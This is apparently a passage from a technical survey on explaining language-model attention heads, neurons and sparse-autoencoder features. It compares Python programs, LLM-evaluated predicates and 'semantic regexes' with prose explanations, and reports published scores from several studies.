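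Other heads in the *HeadVis* study are harder to put into code. Earlier work at Anthropic described one as selecting the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and it behaved similarly when the model was classifying sentiment or following a dialogue between two speakers. It seems to find whatever the model is about to mention. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single behavior, but they had no description precise enough to test against every example.

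Another head picks out the item that doesn't belong in a list. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, though one is in a different country. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the four correct ones. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

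This happened because an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and left information about Zambia at the position of the "a". The later head responded to this information, which isn't visible in the token. A program that takes only the text could still predict the weight, but it would first have to reproduce what the earlier head computed, including the knowledge that the charity is Zambian.

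## Features defined by meaning, where code falls short

One of FIND's hidden functions takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the word has to do with road transport. Schwettmann and colleagues print a run in which GPT-4 queried this function with 25 words. Most of them, such as "cat" and "happiness", returned almost zero. The most informative outputs were these:

| car | bus | motorcycle | scooter | bicycle | train | boat |
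|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.0004 |

GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, which is close, but that label also covers trains. GPT-4 never tried words such as "highway" or "traffic", so its tests couldn't show whether the function responds only to vehicles. FIND requires a description in prose rather than code for functions based on meaning, like this one.

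An obvious program for the road-transport function checks the word against a list:

```python
ROAD = {"car", "bus", "motorcycle", "scooter", "bicycle"}

def road_transport(word):
    return 1.0 if word.strip().lower() in ROAD else 0.0
```

Its predictions have a correlation of 0.94 with the real outputs on the words in the published run. But that list comes from the same run, so the score doesn't measure how accurate its predictions are for new words.

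The program returns 0 for "truck", "taxi" and every other word that isn't on the list. It also can't separate two senses of the same word. A "bus" is also a connection between the parts of a computer, and the program would return 1 for it in an article about circuit boards. FIND's function receives one word at a time, so context doesn't matter there, but a unit in a language model responds to words in sentences. The program also doesn't capture how strongly the function responds to each word. It returns the same value for "car" and "bicycle", although the function returns more than twice as much for "car". Storing the recorded value for each word would fix this only for words already tested.

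The exact outputs would be hard to predict even with the right concept. They are probabilities from Vicuna, the model behind FIND's meaning-based functions, and the 0.41 for "bicycle" means that Vicuna assigned slightly more probability to "no" than to "yes". No rule about bicycles would produce exactly 0.41, and another model given the same instruction would probably return a different number.

### Word lists, parsers and embeddings

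The simplest remedy is a longer word list. It stays exact and anyone can read it, but it grows with every new example, and readers can no longer tell from a list of 500 words what the unit responds to.

Such a list can be shorter with WordNet, a dictionary that NLTK can read. WordNet groups words by sense and links each sense to a more general one, so a program can accept everything under "wheeled vehicle" in a single line. But WordNet's categories may not match the unit's. WordNet puts the ordinary sense of "bus" under public transport, next to "train", so a category that includes the bus also includes the train, for which the function returns only 0.13. "Wheeled vehicle" also includes wheelbarrows. WordNet's links mostly lead from specific kinds to more general ones, so they don't connect "car" with "traffic". WordNet also lists several senses for many words, such as a diving duck for "scooter",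 but doesn't indicate which one a sentence uses.

A parser can resolve some of these ambiguities, such as "the train left" versus "they train every day", because "train" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. Part of speech doesn't help with "coach", which is a noun whether it means a bus or a sports trainer. A program could also check the neighboring words, for example by requiring that someone boards or drives the coach, but each such condition covers only a few sentences.

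Word embeddings replace the list with a measure of similarity. An embedding is a vector for each word, learned from the contexts in which the word appears, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors shows how similar those contexts are. In code:

```python
def road_transport(word):
    v = embed(word)
    score = max(cosine(v, embed(w)) for w in ("car", "bus", "motorcycle"))
    return score if score > 0.6 else 0.0
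```

This program should recognize "truck" and "taxi" without a list, and it returns a graded score. But the score reflects how similarly words are used, which may not be what the unit measures. People write about trains and buses in similar sentences, so "train" would probably score nearly as high as "car", and raising the threshold to exclude "train" might exclude "bicycle" too. An ordinary word embedding also has only one vector for "coach", which mixes the vehicle with the sports trainer. Embedding the whole sentence would reduce that problem, but the program would then depend on a second neural network whose rules nobody has written down.

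### A language model inside the program

The most powerful remedy is to let the program ask a language model. Suppose that `is_true` sends a condition and a text to a model and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no:

```python
def road_transport(word):
    return is_true("has to do with road transport", word)
```

A program that calls a language model handles "truck" and "taxi", and also "bus" if it passes the model the whole sentence. It also nearly copies the hidden function, which is itself an instruction to a language model. But it is really a prose explanation written in Python syntax, and the model inside it does the same job as a simulator and affects the score in the same way.

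The call is more useful when ordinary code does the rest of the work. Consider an invented unit that is active on "bus" and "coach", but only in text about road transport:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    out = []
    for i, t in enumerate(tokens):
        hit = (t.strip().lower() in {"bus", "coach"}
               and is_true("is about road transport", tokens[:i + 1]))
        out.append(10 if hit else 0)
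    return out
```

Here the model answers only one named question and the code determines the rest of the prediction, whereas a simulator would decide everything, including which tokens are active and how strongly. This makes errors easier to trace. If the program wrongly predicts activation on "coach" in a football report, the recorded answer shows whether the model mistook the topic. If the model answered correctly, the error is in the hypothesis. Researchers can also store the answers so that a second run on the same text gives the same score.

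The exact condition also saves money, because Python evaluates the second half of an `and` only if the first half is true. Suppose one token in 10,000 is "bus" or "coach", each call reads 100 tokens, and reading a million tokens costs ten cents. Testing the program on ten million tokens then takes 1,000 calls and costs about a cent. Asking the model about every token would cost $100, far more than using a simulator that reads the text once.

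The condition is still vague. One model may classify an article on car insurance as being about road transport while another may not. The model, its version and the exact prompt are therefore part of the explanation, and a careful test would check whether a different model gives a similar score.

### Predicates with weights

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, use such conditions as parts of statistical models. They call a condition a predicate. If φ is a predicate such as "is sports-related", then ⟦φ⟧ is the function that returns 1 for texts where it is true and 0 for the others, and a language model computes it. Several predicates with weights give each text a score:

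score(x) = w₁⟦φ₁⟧(x) + w₂⟦φ₂⟧(x) + …

In one of their examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. An English article about banking scores −5, an English match report −2, and a Spanish match report 3.

Weights are a way to express degrees. For the road-transport function, a person could write:

```python
def road_transport(word):
    return (0.13 * is_true("is a wheeled vehicle", word)
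          + 0.28 * is_true("normally travels on roads", word)
          + 0.57 * is_true("is a road vehicle with an engine", word))
```

If the model evaluates each condition sensibly, the program returns 0.98 for a car or a bus, 0.41 for a bicycle, 0.13 for a train and 0 for a boat. It returns 0.98 for a motor scooter and 0.41 for a child's scooter, whereas the real function returns 0.54 for the ambiguous word "scooter". The three weights come from the values they reproduce, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Testing them would require new words, such as "tram" and "tractor".

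Finding good predicates automatically is difficult, because nobody can adjust an English phrase by small steps the way one adjusts a number. Zhong and colleagues get around this by working with embeddings first:

1. Replace each predicate with a direction in an embedding space. The similarity between a text and this direction stands in for the yes-or-no answer, and standard numerical methods can optimize it.
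2. Sort a sample of texts by their similarity to the direction, and ask GPT-3.5 what the texts near the end of the list have in common.
3. Have a smaller model, Flan-T5, judge each proposed predicate on the texts, and keep the five whose answers correlate best with the similarity.
4. Find the least useful predicate in the current set and replace it by the same method. Repeat this ten times.

The second step closely resembles explaining a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is also a direction that ranks texts. Only the search uses the embedding. The final model contains English predicates rather than directions, so a person can read it.

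The team tested the method on collections of texts with known categories, and measured how well the learned predicates picked out the same texts as those categories. The table gives average F1 scores for sorting texts into topics and for finding the properties (topic, place and language) that define 20 classes of news articles.

| Method | Topics | Classes of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model for predicates directly | 0.27 | 0.51 |
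| Full method without repeated replacement | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Full method without the embedding search | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Repeated revision helped here, as it did for programs. The individual results also show why running a predicate is better than reading it. On a set of encyclopedia articles, the method learned "sports" where the true category was "athlete", and "music" where it was "artist". GPT-4 rated both pairs as related but different in meaning. But "sports" picked out almost the same articles as "athlete", with an F1 of 0.98, while "music" and "artist" matched much less closely, with an F1 of 0.37.

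The main drawback is the amount of computation. With five candidates per round and ten rounds, a collection of 2,048 texts needs about 100,000 yes-or-no judgments, which is why Zhong and colleagues describe the method as slow. They mention explaining what activates a neuron as a possible use, but they tested the method only on collections of texts and images, not on the units of a network. Those collections were also cleaner than a unit's activations are likely to be, because a true set of predicates existed.

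### Semantic regexes

A regular expression can match "p.m." but not "a time of day, however it is written". In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) extend the notation to do both. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added an element to the language whenever they met a recurring pattern it couldn't express, until it could describe every feature they examined.

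The language has three primitives. A symbol stands for an exact string, a lexeme for a word in all its grammatical forms, and a field for a category of meaning. Modifiers restrict a pattern to a context, put patterns in sequence, offer alternatives, or make a part optional. The last column of this table shows what is needed to match each element automatically.

| Element | Example | Matches | Needed to match it |
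|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" | String comparison |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" | A dictionary of word forms |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" | A list if the category is small, otherwise a model |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state", but not in "blue skies" | A model |
| Sequence with an optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose", "a daisy" | Ordinary code, once the parts have matches |

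These are some of the descriptions for real features, with their meanings on the right:

```
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]            a time followed by "p.m."
[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]           "expected to", "expects to"
@{:context coding:}([:symbol for:])      "for" in computer code
[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]      clothing, or the name Ernest
```

The third one can be written directly as the program for "bus" and "coach", using "for" as the exact test and "is computer code" as the question for the model. The last one shows how the notation handles a feature that responds to two unrelated things.

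A program has to state which token a feature responds to and how strongly, but a semantic regex specifies neither. For example, Boggust, Ren and colleagues describe a feature for a politician's last name after a title as `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. The pattern matches all of "Senator Smith", although the feature responds only to the name. A text either matches or doesn't, so the notation can't express the difference in response strength between the car and the bicycle.

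Fields also have some of the ambiguity of prose. `[:field color:]` matches examples of colors, while the instructions to the explainer use `[:field run:]` for words that mean nearly the same as "run", such as "jog". For one feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, the explainer wrote `[:field musician:]`, which seems to include the word "guitarist". Even symbols are slightly ambiguous, because the language has no rule for whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit".

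### Semantic regexes against prose

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of prose descriptions, using 100 features per layer from one sparse-autoencoder collection for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the descriptions. It even judged whether a text contained an exact symbol, which one line of code could have checked without error. Nobody ran the patterns as programs, so the scores measure how well a language model uses the notation.

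The explainer saw five examples per feature for the shorter prose descriptions, 20 for the longer ones and ten for the semantic regexes. These are the average scores for GPT-2:

| Score | What it tests | Short prose | Long prose | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the description activate the feature? | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | Can the judge recognize texts that activate it? | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
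| Fuzzing | Can the judge recognize the right tokens? | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | Do texts that fit the description activate it more? | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | Do the texts that fit best activate it? | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | Does amplifying the feature produce text that fits? | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Semantic regexes have a lower average score than the longer prose in 17 of 18 comparisons across the three collections, so Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language is generous. The exception is clarity on one Gemma collection, where semantic regexes lead by 0.02. The gap is largest for purity, at 0.12 to 0.19. The researchers' statistical tests, which allow a deficit of 5%, support equal accuracy in five cases. Semantic regexes compare well with the shorter prose on clarity and detection.

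The notation may not account for the entire deficit. The longer prose came from twice as many examples, and GPT-4o-mini had learned the notation from a short definition and a few samples. The team saw it misuse the notation both when writing and when judging. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the semantic regexes still trailed the longer prose on 520 GPT-2 features, by 0.04 on detection and 0.12 on purity. A fairer test would give each format the same examples and match the symbols with code.

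All the recognition tests used equal numbers of active and random texts, which makes overly broad fields and sentences look better than they are.

The structure had clearer benefits for length and consistency. The median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for the longer prose and 55 for the shorter. When the explainer described the same feature several times from different examples, it gave identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the shorter prose and zero for the longer. Consistent wording makes it easier to find features with the same function. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma both got the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. Using the notation for all the GPT-2 features in the collection costs only about $65.

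The team also counted the elements in 1,000 descriptions per layer. Toward the later layers, descriptions became longer and used fewer lexemes and more fields. If the descriptions are roughly right, exact matching should cover features best in the early layers, and programs for later layers would need more calls to a model.

To test whether people could use semantic regexes, Boggust and colleagues gave descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features to 24 AI experts at their own organization. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation. Semantic regexes did as well as or better than prose descriptions on nine of the 12 features.

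One feature was active on phrases such as "expected to". The prose description added that the phrase is common in statements about the future. One participant took this as a condition and offered a sentence about the phrase's meaning as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. Another participant, given a prose description of hours in the "p.m." format, wrote about the evening and left out "p.m.". Every participant who saw the semantic regex included "p.m.". However, semantic regexes were sometimes too brief. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly because it responds to days within full sentences.

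Participants needed only a brief explanation and one example, which is some evidence against Huang and colleagues' concern that a more formal language would require training. But the participants were experts who work with language models, and the team chose features for which both descriptions were already accurate, so the study doesn't show how people cope with a wrong or complicated expression.

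### No Python yet for neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used a language model to write Python that predicts the activations of neurons or sparse-autoencoder features in a real language model, though informal attempts may exist. Hayes and colleagues generated programs only for attention heads. The closest work they cite on neurons is Mu and Andreas's search over logical formulas, and they describe the explanations that language models have written for neurons and features as natural-language ones.

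Some methods produce exact patterns without a language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes neuron graphs, a 2023 method that extracts the texts that strongly activate a neuron and compresses them into a graph of token sequences. The researchers applied it to models with an activation function that encourages each neuron to respond to a single concept. Precision and recall were high in the early layers and fell gradually in later ones, as one would expect if later neurons depend less on particular tokens.

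The rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted from the weights of GPT-2 small are the closest thing to code for sparse-autoencoder features. In the first layer, the rules are patterns of words. In later layers, a rule combines features of the layer's input. One of these may stand for something like "Canadian city", and the program can read its value from the network instead of querying an outside model. The result is exact and repeatable, but the program can no longer run without the network, and the reader has to rely on a description of the input feature that may be wrong. Friedman and colleagues also found a few features that depend on counts, such as whether one word has appeared more often than another, which a line of Python can express but a semantic regex can't.

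Other recent systems use code only to test an explanation, as Khan and colleagues' agents did for circuits. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), agents similarly run code that tests hypotheses about sparse-autoencoder features on real activations. The code ranks the hypotheses by seven measures, including embedding similarity, effect size and a judge model's verdict.

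*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) explains neurons in English, but with a structure similar to a program's. It breaks a first explanation of a neuron into single conditions that a test could refute, groups the conditions by meaning, and revises one explanation per group according to how well it predicts activations. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Up to five rounds of revision raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, to between 0.39 and 0.66. But each score covers only one meaning. A program would have to join the meanings with `or`, give each an activation level, and predict the neuron's activations as a whole.

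The results for attention heads are a poor guide to how well programs would predict these features, because a program that always predicts attention to the first token can score well on many heads. The equivalent program for a feature, which always predicts no activity, gets an IoU of 0, so any score above 0 has to come from identifying what activates the feature.

Features that respond to spelling, fixed phrases or markup are the natural place to start writing code explanations. *Beyond Token Scale* contains a test that could select them. A judge model reads ten texts that strongly activate a feature and looks for a common explanation. It assigns level 1 if a single rule about the surface of the text explains at least eight of them, level 2 if a concept is the best explanation for at least six, and level 0 if no rule covers six. The researchers use the test to count features that represent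 concepts, and a feature counts only if no surface rule is sufficient. Someone writing code explanations could instead use it to identify level 1 features and explain them with plain code, using calls to a model only for level 2. The selection would be imperfect, because the judge sees only texts that strongly activate the feature, and these can make a feature that represents a concept look like one that responds to a single word.
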